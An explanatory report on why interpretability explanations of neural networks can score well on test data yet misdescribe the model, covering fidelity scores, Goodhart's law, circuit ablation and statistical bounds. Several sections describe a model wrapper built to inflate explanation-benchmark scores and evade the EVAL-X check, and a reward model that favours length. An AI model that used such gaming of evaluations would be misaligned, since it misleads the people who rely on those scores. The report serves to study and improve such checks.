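# Explanations of AI models that fit the test data and fail elsewhere: how it happens and how to check

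## How an explanation can fit a sample and misdescribe the model

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process sets automatically. Developers design the training, but they rarely know how the finished network produces its outputs. Interpretability researchers try to find out. They might produce a short decision rule that imitates the network, a diagram of the parts that carry out one task, a list of the concepts that a layer represents, or an English sentence about what makes a single neuron fire. In this report, the target model is the trained network under study, and an explanation is any simpler account, such as these, that a person can use to make predictions about it.

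People want an explanation's predictions mostly for inputs that nobody has tried, because the model's outputs on tried inputs are already on record. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the hope of anticipating failures and unsafe behaviour in unfamiliar situations. But researchers have to build an explanation from a finite set of inputs, the discovery sample, and they usually judge it on similar inputs. A good score may therefore not show how well the explanation predicts the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

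### A model that computes the absolute value

Suppose the target model returns the absolute value of a number x, so that 3 and −3 both give 3. A researcher who does not know this collects a discovery sample that happens to contain only positive numbers, and proposes the explanation "it returns x". This explanation correctly predicts every output in the sample, but at x = −1 it predicts −1, while the model returns 1.

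Fidelity is how closely the predictions drawn from an explanation agree with the target model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. One way to score it is to average the disagreement over the n inputs of the sample:

sample(e) = (1/n) × [ d(f(x₁), e(x₁)) + … + d(f(xₙ), e(xₙ)) ]

Here f is the target model, e is the explanation, and d is a measure of how far apart two outputs are (here, the absolute difference). The explanation "it returns x" gets a perfect score of zero on any sample of positive numbers, however large the sample. If the inputs are instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average disagreement is 0.5, because half the inputs are negative and the error on those averages 1.

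The same formula also applies to richer explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes the average over queries, and a query can be about an experiment inside the network, such as what it would output if someone set one activation to a chosen value.

Fidelity is about agreement. Whether the explanation describes the computation that the model actually performs is a separate matter, mechanistic faithfulness. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, illustrates it with sorting algorithms: many different procedures put a list in the same order. He also writes the absolute value as a tiny network with two units. Each unit is a ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero:

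|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

On a sample of positive numbers, the second unit always outputs zero. A researcher could delete that unit (an ablation), see no change in the model's output, and wrongly conclude that the unit does nothing. Looking inside the model does not help if the inputs never activate the part being studied.

An explanation can also match the model's output on every input and still misdescribe how the model computes it. If a network outputs the absolute value of a number, the explanation "square the input, then take the positive root" is right for every number, even if nothing in the network squares anything. Experiments on components narrow down the candidate explanations, but Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that the same intervention effect can fit different accounts of what a component does. In their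 example from neuroscience, suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once, whereas permanent damage to the region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden intervention also disturbs circuits downstream, so its effect does not isolate what the region contributes.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than as a yes-or-no question. This makes sense in the toy case, where "it returns x" correctly describes one of the two units wherever that unit is active.

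### Where the distance comes from

The distance between the score on the sample and what the user wants has three sources, and it helps to write them as a sum. Let source(e) be the expected disagreement over all inputs from the place the discovery sample came from. Let use(e) be the expected disagreement over the inputs the user cares about. And let want(e) be the shortfall in whatever the user was really after, on the same scale. Then

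want(e) − sample(e) = [source(e) − sample(e)] + [use(e) − source(e)] + [want(e) − use(e)]

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is true by construction. Often nobody can compute want(e), and then the sum is useful only for distinguishing different failures. We call the three brackets the sampling gap, the generalisation gap and the measurement gap.

The sampling gap arises first by chance, because an explanation's average score on a few inputs will differ from its average over all of them, in either direction. Picking the explanation with the best score then favors those whose scores are too high. Suppose a target model answers yes or no, and a thousand worthless explanations guess its answers by coin flip. On ten inputs, each explanation has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the model every time. The chance that at least one of the thousand does so is about 62%, and a researcher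 who keeps the best scorer will then keep a worthless explanation with a perfect score.

*The Dead Salmons* takes its name from a famous case of this. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for their number, so it found some that significantly predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper shows the same effect in BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random. Some of the model's internal signals correlate "significantly" with whether a film review is positive.

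The generalisation gap is what remains when sampling luck is ruled out and the inputs change. In the absolute-value example, the sampling gap is exactly zero, so the generalisation gap is the whole problem, and testing more positive numbers would never reveal it. On positive numbers, "it returns x", "it returns |x|" and "it returns x or zero, whichever is larger" all score perfectly, but at −1 they predict −1, 1 and 0. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this non-identifiability and treats it as the deeper problem: several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, and their claims can diverge without limit on unseen data.

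Researchers can tell these two gaps apart in practice, at least for ordinary classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) split a drop in accuracy in much this way. They rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance accounts for about one point either way. If years of tuning on the old test sets had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, but they tended to lose less than older ones. The more likely cause was a slight shift towards harder images, despite the team's efforts to avoid any shift.

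An explanation can score well because the score measures the wrong thing. One common kind of explanation highlights the words in a text that supposedly determined the model's answer. A popular score for these explanations, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are deleted. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) gave a model a wrapper that detects when words are missing from a text and adjusts the model's confidence to raise the score. On film reviews, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness for one highlighting method from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or the highlights on ordinary reviews. With the wrapper, random highlighting scored 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that the best method scored without it.

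### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Searching for the explanation with the best fidelity score makes that score a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this collapse can happen, which correspond fairly well to the three gaps.

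In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for noise in the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts by height alone and gets players whose height is more exceptional than their skill. In a search over explanations, the noise includes chance features of the sample, so this variant falls mainly under the sampling gap, though any imperfect score will produce some of it.

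Extremal Goodhart happens when a relationship that held under earlier conditions fails under new ones. It corresponds to the generalisation gap, and Manheim and Garrabrant connect it to out-of-sample prediction. The relationship can fail because it was a simplification that only held locally, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or because the rule itself changes at a boundary, as the absolute value does at zero. The correspondence is inexact because, in their account, the optimiser's own selection pushes the system into the new region, whereas the new inputs to an explanation often come from the outside world.

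The remaining two variants mostly concern the measurement gap. In causal Goodhart, someone optimizes a feature that correlates with quality without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a simple example. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automatic grader learns to favor length, and selecting by its grades yields longer answers that are no better. A grader of written explanations could have the same weakness. Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. The wrapper built by Hsia and colleagues shows what a developer who cared about the benchmark but not the explanation could do.

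### When selection weakens the link, and when it reverses it

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a simple model, measure = goal + error. For explanations, the measure is a candidate's score (higher is now better), the goal is the candidate's fidelity where the user needs it, and the error is the difference between them. Selection means keeping only candidates that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold.

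If goal and error are independent and both follow the normal bell curve, selection keeps working, with a discount. Counting from the average,

expected goal = measure × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

When the goal and the error have equal variances, a candidate that scores 2 above average is on expectation only 1 above average on the goal. The top scorer is therefore expected to fall short of its score, but it is still the best choice. Among the top candidates, the score's correlation with the goal falls towards zero, though extremely slowly, so the score becomes less useful for ranking them. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, call this case benign. They show that it stays benign when goal and error are correlated, as long as the goal varies more than the error.

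Rare but enormous errors change the picture. Let the goal lie between 0 and 1, and let the error follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. To pass a threshold m, a candidate with goal g needs an error of at least m − g. Under a power law with exponent β, an error that clears a bar overshoots it on average by an amount proportional to the bar's height, so the expected measure of a candidate that passes is

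m + (m − g) / (β − 2)

If β = 4 and m = 2, a candidate that passes has an expected measure of 3 if its goal is 0, the worst possible, and 2.5 if its goal is 1, the best possible. Among candidates that pass, the worse ones therefore score higher on average. If the error follows an exponential distribution instead, the expected overshoot is the same for every candidate, and the score stops being informative. As the threshold rises, the average goal first improves, then drops back towards that of a random pick.

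El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for such thick-tailed errors. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

The outcome is worse still when the worst candidates have the largest errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the expected goal falls to its minimum as the measure rises. Many fidelity scores have a ceiling, such as 100% agreement, which rules out infinite tails, but the worst explanations can still have the largest errors. For example, a lookup table of the model's outputs on the discovery sample scores 100% there and is useless as an explanation on every other input. A search that ranks by the sample score alone will place it above a rule that agrees with the model 95% of the time, both on the sample and elsewhere.

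### Is this only overfitting?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang accept that overfitting overlaps with Goodhart's law, and say it can count as an instance of the law. The goal is expected performance on all data from the source, and the measure is average performance on the training set. This is a reply, for overfitting only, to a sceptic who may say that a law from monetary economics adds nothing because machine learning already has good names for most of these failures, such as overfitting for the lookup table and distribution shift for the one-sided sample.

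The sceptic has a better case for distribution shift. If somebody guesses "it returns x" and never compares it with anything, its failure at −1 is distribution shift and involves no optimisation. Selection occurs when a researcher tries several rules and keeps the simplest one with a perfect score. On positive numbers, that procedure always selects "it returns x" over "it returns |x|".

Keeping the cases apart matters in practice because they call for different checks. Testing fresh inputs from the same source is enough to expose the lookup table, but it will never expose "it returns x", because that requires testing a negative number. Testing more ordinary film reviews wouldn't expose the wrapper, because the wrapper doesn't change the model's behaviour on them. To find it, somebody has to ask what the score was measuring.

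## Turn the explanation into predictions and choose a fidelity score

Before anyone can score an explanation, they have to get predictions out of it. How they do this depends on the kind of explanation.

### Running each kind of explanation

The easiest explanation to turn into predictions is a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate the target model. A researcher gives both models the same input and compares the outputs. A written description, such as "this neuron fires on words for animals", needs a reader, either a person or another language model, who uses it to predict how strongly the neuron will fire on a new text. The score then depends on the reader as well as the description, because a careless reader can make a good description look wrong.

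A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is thought to carry out one task. Its parts only work inside the network, so the researcher tests it by running the whole network and ablating everything outside the circuit (replacing those signals with uninformative values). If the network's output barely changes, the circuit is enough for the task.

The usual example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", a language model should continue with "Anna". Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe four things a researcher can put in place of the outside signals:

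- zeros
- signals disturbed by random noise
- the component's average over many prompts (mean ablation)
- the component's value on a different prompt, for example one with three different names (resample ablation)

Replacing activations with zeros or noise can push the network into states it never enters in normal use. Averages and resampled values stay closer to normal, but they preserve whatever information the prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next. An IOI circuit tested with zero ablation therefore has to include the parts that make the network output a name at all, while one tested with mean ablation needs only the parts that determine the right name.

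Miller and colleagues demonstrate the difference on a tiny network compiled from a known program, which computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only each character's position. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling replaces the signal with an identical copy and the connection looks unnecessary. Zeroing the connection removes the information and breaks the program. Three circuit-finding algorithms had seemed unable to recover this network's true circuit, but that circuit had been defined using zeroing, while the algorithms were run with resampling. When both used the same kind of ablation, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

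A researcher may also propose a high-level causal model, which is a small program with named intermediate steps, and map each step to a place in the network. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposal is that a certain place holds the sum of the first two. On the input (1, 2, 3) the place should hold 3, and on (4, 5, 9) it should hold 9. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but overwrites that place with the value it holds when the input is (4, 5, 9). If the proposal is right, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. If the place instead holds the sum of the last two numbers, the output is 1 + 14 = 15. This test is called an interchange intervention, and it can distinguish proposals that give the same answers on every ordinary input.

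Causal scrubbing uses the same kind of swap, but with a replacement value that should leave the output unchanged. For the run on (1, 2, 3), the value could come from (0, 3, 7), whose first two numbers also add up to 3. The output should then stay at 6. If the place held only the first number, the output would fall to 5. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the method as making these swaps for every connection in the proposed circuit and filling all the other connections with values from random inputs.

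The full procedure takes a lot of compute because the number of paths through a network grows exponentially and, according to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), each path needs part of a separate run. That paper's search algorithm, ACDC, tests only hypotheses in which a path either matters or doesn't. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three formal tests and full causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, as the strictest.

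### Three common scores

The simplest score is the same-prediction rate, the share of inputs on which the explanation and the target model give the same answer. It ignores how close the call was. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities instead:

KL = p₁ × ln(p₁/q₁) + … + pₖ × ln(pₖ/qₖ)

Here p₁ to pₖ are the target model's probabilities for the k possible answers, and q₁ to qₖ are the explanation's. The divergence is zero if the two sets are identical, and it grows when the explanation gives a low probability to an answer that has a high probability under the model.

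These two scores can rank explanations in opposite orders. If the model's probabilities for two answers are 60% and 40% and the explanation's are 90% and 10%, they pick the same answer, but the divergence is 0.31. If the model's probabilities are 51% and 49% and the explanation's are 49% and 51%, they pick different answers, but the divergence is only 0.0008.

For circuits, the most common score is the circuit faithfulness score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use this version:

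faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here, m is average performance on the task, G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the "empty circuit", the network with everything ablated. In the IOI task, m is usually the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's. Logits are the raw scores a language model gives to each possible next word before it turns them into probabilities.

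Suppose the full model averages 4.0, the empty circuit −1.0 and the circuit 3.5. Then

faithfulness = (3.5 − (−1.0)) / (4.0 − (−1.0)) = 4.5 / 5.0 = 0.9

so the circuit recovers 90% of the distance between the fully ablated network and the intact one.

A circuit whose logit difference is 7 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half also averages 3.5, so its faithfulness is also 0.9. If the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on every prompt, the circuit's is much too large on half of them, and on the rest the circuit favors neither name. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.5 on every prompt would be a far better explanation.

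Measuring the distance on each prompt before averaging solves this, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness this way. With absolute differences, the steady circuit has an average error of 0.5 and the erratic one 3.5. A stricter option is to report the largest error on any prompt.

### What averages have hidden in published circuits

The best-known circuit for the IOI task consists of 26 attention heads (components that move information between words) in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Its discoverers reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, but Miller and colleagues got very different scores when they varied the test. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores, and the version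 of the test that best matched the discoverers' hypothesis had a median score well above 100%.

The score also depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 8 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 3. Averaging the logit differences first gives 3.5 / 4.5, or 78%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 300%) / 2, or 175%. On the real circuit, a few prompts had percentages in the tens of thousands. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

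A score above 100% is a mismatch, because the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the model does. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore split faithfulness into two measures, each taken over a range of circuit sizes. The area under the faithfulness curve suits a search for components that help with the task. The area between the curve and 1 (100%) suits an explanation of everything the model does, and it counts a faithfulness of 1.4 as an error of 0.4.

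The same-prediction rate can also mislead, because it can be high even when an explanation reproduces few of the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI prompts, and it preferred the wrong name on only 884. An explanation that always gives the right name would match the model 99.1% of the time and reproduce none of its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on the prompts that the model gets right and wrong. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956 and matches 99.5% of the model's correct answers, but it reproduces only 15.2% of its errors. Guessing randomly between the two names would reproduce about half of them.

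A model's wrong answers often win by small margins, which makes them harder to reproduce. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, several gaps on a science quiz shrank, but every IOI gap remained. The original circuit's faithfulness of 0.956 had given no sign that anything was missing, but they searched for missing pieces and added 63 head-and-position combinations. On 26,000 new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

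### When someone optimises the score

So far the scores have only misled researchers who read them carelessly. They can do worse when someone optimises them. Hsia and colleagues aimed their wrapper, which recognises incomplete texts, at ERASER, a benchmark whose two main scores are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They define sufficiency as the model's confidence when it sees only the highlighted words, minus its confidence on the full text. Let c be the confidence on the full text, h the confidence on the highlighted words and r the confidence on the rest. Then

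comprehensiveness + sufficiency = (c − r) + (h − c) = h − r

which can never be more than 1. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the sum averaged 0.05 over four highlighting methods. With the wrapper, it averaged 0.88, and for one method it reached the maximum of 1.00. Even randomly highlighted words scored 0.77.

Hsia and colleagues also got around EVAL-X, a method designed to detect highlights that merely encode the model's answer. EVAL-X uses a separate evaluator model to predict the right label from the highlighted words. For each film review, Hsia and colleagues took the model's answer and highlighted the ten words in the review most typical of that answer in the training data, using nothing else from the model. The evaluator still got 83.7% of the reviews right, compared with 92.5% for the model on full reviews, and the drop was too small for EVAL-X to flag the highlights.

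Zhou and Shah (2022) are more hopeful in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. They propose having a computer search directly for the word highlights with the best score, instead of choosing them by a rule of thumb. Their beam search ranks a sentence's words by importance, one word at a time, and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On a classifier of film-review sentences, it reached 0.720 on a combination of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best existing method.

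Zhou and Shah then checked whether the gain carried over to four other metrics. The search came first on one: removing words in the order it ranked them changed the classifier's answer after 25.2% of the words, compared with 28.1% for LIME. It came third on two others, close behind the leaders on one of them. Random rankings beat every real method on the fourth metric, which Zhou and Shah judged to be flawed. They also planted words in the training data that determined the right answer, so they knew which words a good explanation should identify. The search did about as well as existing methods overall, and did best when the planted text matched the way the target score works. They concluded that these tests largely dispel the worry about Goodhart's law.

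That conclusion seems a little strong for one classifier and short sentences, especially as the four other metrics also work by deleting or inserting words. But it doesn't conflict with the ERASER result, because Zhou and Shah searched over explanations of a fixed model, whereas Hsia and colleagues changed the model. Optimising a score looks much safer when the people who want a high score can't also change the model.

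### Higher scores for worse circuits

Circuit search algorithms routinely optimize faithfulness, using it to decide which connections to keep. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can lead a search to the wrong circuit even when it has already found a better one. Overwriting the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so they compute under conditions that don't occur in the intact model. The paper calls this context distortion. A circuit may get a high score because it works well with the replacement signals, even if it reproduces the model's behavior less accurately than another circuit does.

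To test this, Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit would normally preserve more behavior. Each circuit got a faithfulness score F, based on KL divergence, on 100 prompts. It also got a behavior score Q on 100 other prompts, which for most tasks is the share of answers that match the intact model's. If B is the circuit with the better behavior and W the one with the worse, the pair is misranked when

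Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

They began without a search algorithm, taking published circuits for four tasks, removing some parts and adding the same number of others at random. With resampled values, F misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits, depending on the task. The lowest rate was for Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes the end year of a time span, which must be later than the start year. When F used zeros instead of resampled values, it misranked 53.4% of the Greater-Than pairs. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on Q.

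F also misranked circuits found by real searches. Geng and colleagues ran four search algorithms 30 times on each task and compared circuits from the same algorithm. With resampling, F misranked 13.2% of the pairs for the best algorithm and 24.4% for the worst. Other scores didn't help much. Across all pairs, KL divergence misranked 18.0%, the logit difference 16.4% and a difference in probabilities 17.6%.

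Most of these mistakes made little difference, however. The worse circuit was on average only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points behind the better one, depending on the algorithm. With 100 test prompts, one point is a single prompt, so some of the misrankings are probably due to chance.

The most direct evidence for context distortion comes from a restoration test. Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs in which the gap in Q was at least half a point and the misranking recurred on the second set of prompts. For each pair, they restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits and left the rest ablated. The better circuit then got the higher faithfulness score in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that had used resampling.

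They tried up to 50 random sets of connections per pair, so some could have worked by luck, but they counted a success only if it also held on the second set of prompts. Small repairs were often enough, and restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections fixed 60 cases.

But Q is itself an ablation score. It measures how well a circuit does with resampled values everywhere else, so "better" here means better under resampling. The jump to 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that using zeros and using resampled values rank circuits differently, but not which ranking is right. On this task, Q checks only whether the circuit's year is late enough, not whether the circuit matches the model.

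Geng and colleagues note that the restored signals may give a circuit information that it would not compute by itself, so they don't propose restoration as a new score. Isolating a circuit without distorting its context remains an open problem. Mostly the same team wrote *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, so it would be good for other groups to repeat both results.

### Why the criteria disagree, and what to report

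Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, explain why this kind of conflict is to be expected. They study explanations that highlight features of the input or give each feature a number for its importance, but the reasoning carries over to circuits. In their worked example, a model's score is 20 when four features are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different importance to the features:

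| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Error in predicting single removals (lower is better) | Score lost when only the top two features stay (lower is better) | Score lost when the top two features go (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one criterion, and all the measurements are correct. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the word "faithful" leaves open what an explanation is supposed to show about the model. A list of important features might mean that the model's answer depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. Every score depends on choices about which inputs to compare, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. Only the purpose of the explanation can justify those choices.

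They apply this to American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A common method splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by the full 4. If the recorded credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues advise evaluators to report the choices behind a score and the reasons for them.

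Circuits can similarly be scored on whether they are enough for the task or on whether the model depends on them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports both, using faithfulness for the first and completeness for the second. Completeness measures the performance left after ablating the circuit, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Neither score can replace the other, because other components may compensate when the circuit is removed, as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out.

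For a circuit, then, a reasonable minimum is to report these together:

- the same-prediction rate, separately for inputs that the model gets right and wrong, as Zhang and colleagues recommend
- the KL divergence for each input, with its spread as well as its average
- the faithfulness score next to a score for removing the circuit
- the size of the circuit, the ablation method and the reason for choosing it

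The first two also work for surrogates. If a second reasonable kind of ablation reverses the ranking of two circuits, a researcher shouldn't call either one more faithful without saying which ablation fits the purpose.

Controls also help, although some are easy to pass. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Every circuit ranked first, so this check mainly rules out worthless circuits. For claims about a single attention head, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) sets three conditions. Researchers should verify what their code actually sets to zero, use a continuous score that isn't already near its limit, and compare the head with matched controls on data that they didn't use to select it. They should also describe the prompts used to get each number, because a circuit with excellent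 scores can still fail on other versions of the same task.

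## Choose the inputs the explanation must answer for

A fidelity result only concerns the inputs that somebody ran. Suppose a model labels English film reviews as positive or negative, and a researcher proposes a short rule that predicts its labels. There are five kinds of inputs on which to test the rule, listed here roughly from the mildest to the most severe:

| Inputs tested | Example | What a pass supports |
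|---|---|---|
| The discovery sample | The reviews used to find the rule | The rule summarises the model's behaviour on these reviews |
| Fresh inputs from the same source | Other reviews from the same site and years | The rule predicts the model on such reviews, on average |
| Planned shifts | Much longer reviews, more deeply nested sentences, other wording, Spanish reviews, restaurant reviews | The rule survives the particular shifts tested |
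| Unnatural inputs | Reviews with words deleted or swapped at random | The rule predicts how the model responds to these edits |
| Every input in a stated region | All versions of a review with up to two words replaced from a fixed list | The rule has no exceptions in the region |

The order is approximate, because a rule could predict the effect of deleting words and still fail on Spanish reviews. The last row requires an exhaustive check or a mathematical proof.

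An explanation that passes a test on one planned shift in the inputs can still fail on the opposite shift. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a network trained to predict Californian house prices on the middle 80% of the income distribution. The fidelity of a linear surrogate fell to 0.289 on the lowest-income tenth of homes, where 1 is a perfect match, but held up on the highest-income tenth.

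### How many inputs a test needs

Suppose the rule agrees with the model on 90% of 200 fresh reviews. The true rate, over all reviews from that source, is probably a little different. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the difference. With n independent inputs, the measured rate lies within

margin = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true rate, except with a probability of at most δ. For n = 200 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.10. The researcher can therefore be 95% confident that the true agreement is at least about 80%. Halving the margin takes four times as many reviews.

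This margin applies to a single rule fixed before the test. If the researcher scores 1,000 candidate rules on the same 200 reviews and keeps the best, the margin has to hold for all 1,000 at once. Dividing δ by 1,000 widens it to about 0.16, so a winner that scores 90% may have a true agreement of only 74%. The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates (a million gives 0.21), but if the search uses the scores to decide what to try next, the researcher has to count every rule the search could have produced. It is simpler to pick the winner on one set of 200 reviews and test it on another 200, which brings the margin back to 0.10.

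Even a rule with a perfect test score can fail on other reviews. If the rule disagrees with the model on 1% of reviews, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 300 reviews is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing none in 300 therefore rules out disagreement rates much above 1%, but not 1% itself. On a site with 100,000 reviews, a 1% rate could mean that the rule wrongly predicts the model's output on 1,000 of them.

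None of these calculations covers a shift, because they all assume that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs the user cares about. How much worse things can get depends on the total variation distance between the two sources. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of inputs. The inputs on which the explanation and the model disagree are one such set, so

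disagreement in use ≤ disagreement at the source + total variation distance

The disagreement rate can rise by this much. In the absolute-value example, the distance between numbers from 0 to 1 and numbers spread evenly from −1 to 1 is 0.5, and switching from the first to the second raises the disagreement rate of "it returns x" from 0 to 0.5.

The bound is useful when only a small share of the inputs changes. If 5% of the reviews in use are of a new kind and the rest come from the old source, the distance is at most 0.05, and a disagreement rate of 2% can rise to at most 7%. English and Spanish reviews hardly overlap, so the distance between them is close to 1 and the bound allows any disagreement rate, which means the explanation has to be tested on Spanish reviews directly.

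### Explanations that cover only a neighbourhood

Many explanations are only meant to hold near one input. LIME, the best-known method for producing them, makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words. It then runs the model on the copies and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. Researchers can make as many copies as they like, so there is little risk of overfitting. Other methods, such as MAPLE, fit every local formula to the same set of real inputs, giving more weight to those near the input being explained. Real inputs are limited, so these formulas can overfit.

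Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, prove a bound on this overfitting. They take a real input and a point near it, and measure how well the explanation made for the nearby point predicts the model's output on the real input. With high probability, the average squared error satisfies

error on fresh inputs ≤ error on the m fitted inputs + constant × ρ × R × ln m

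R measures how flexible the local formulas are, and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The other factor, ρ, measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if they all coincide and √m if none overlap, in which case it cancels the shrinking of R and extra data don't tighten the bound.

In a simplified case, where every neighbourhood covers the same share s of the data evenly, ρ equals 1/√s and ρ/√m equals 1/√(sm), where sm is the number of fitted inputs inside one neighbourhood. With 10,000 inputs and neighbourhoods that cover 1% of the data, each local formula generalises roughly as if it had been fitted to only 100 inputs. Widening the neighbourhoods brings in more inputs, but a simple formula then fits them less well.

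Li and colleagues tested this on neural networks trained on several standard regression datasets. As the neighbourhoods widened, the gap between fitted and fresh inputs narrowed in most cases. The bound concerns the average over many explanations, so an individual explanation can still be poor. The bound is too loose to be useful for images, because their neighbourhoods barely overlap.

Neighbourhoods can also be too small for outsiders to check. In an example from *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024), the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. Any linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong on at least a sixth of the data in its neighbourhood or has a neighbourhood that contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features.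 With 20 features, that is less than one input in a billion, so an auditor who sees only the decisions and explanations for randomly drawn inputs would need on the order of a billion of them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model.

An explanation can have a low average error over a neighbourhood of inputs and still have a high error on the cases people apply it to. Suppose an explanation of a loan approval rests on four yes-or-no features. Readers will apply it to other applicants who match on all four. If the test inputs are made by flipping each feature with a probability of one half, only 1 in 16 will match. An average error of 2% could come entirely from these matching inputs, and their error rate would then be 32%.

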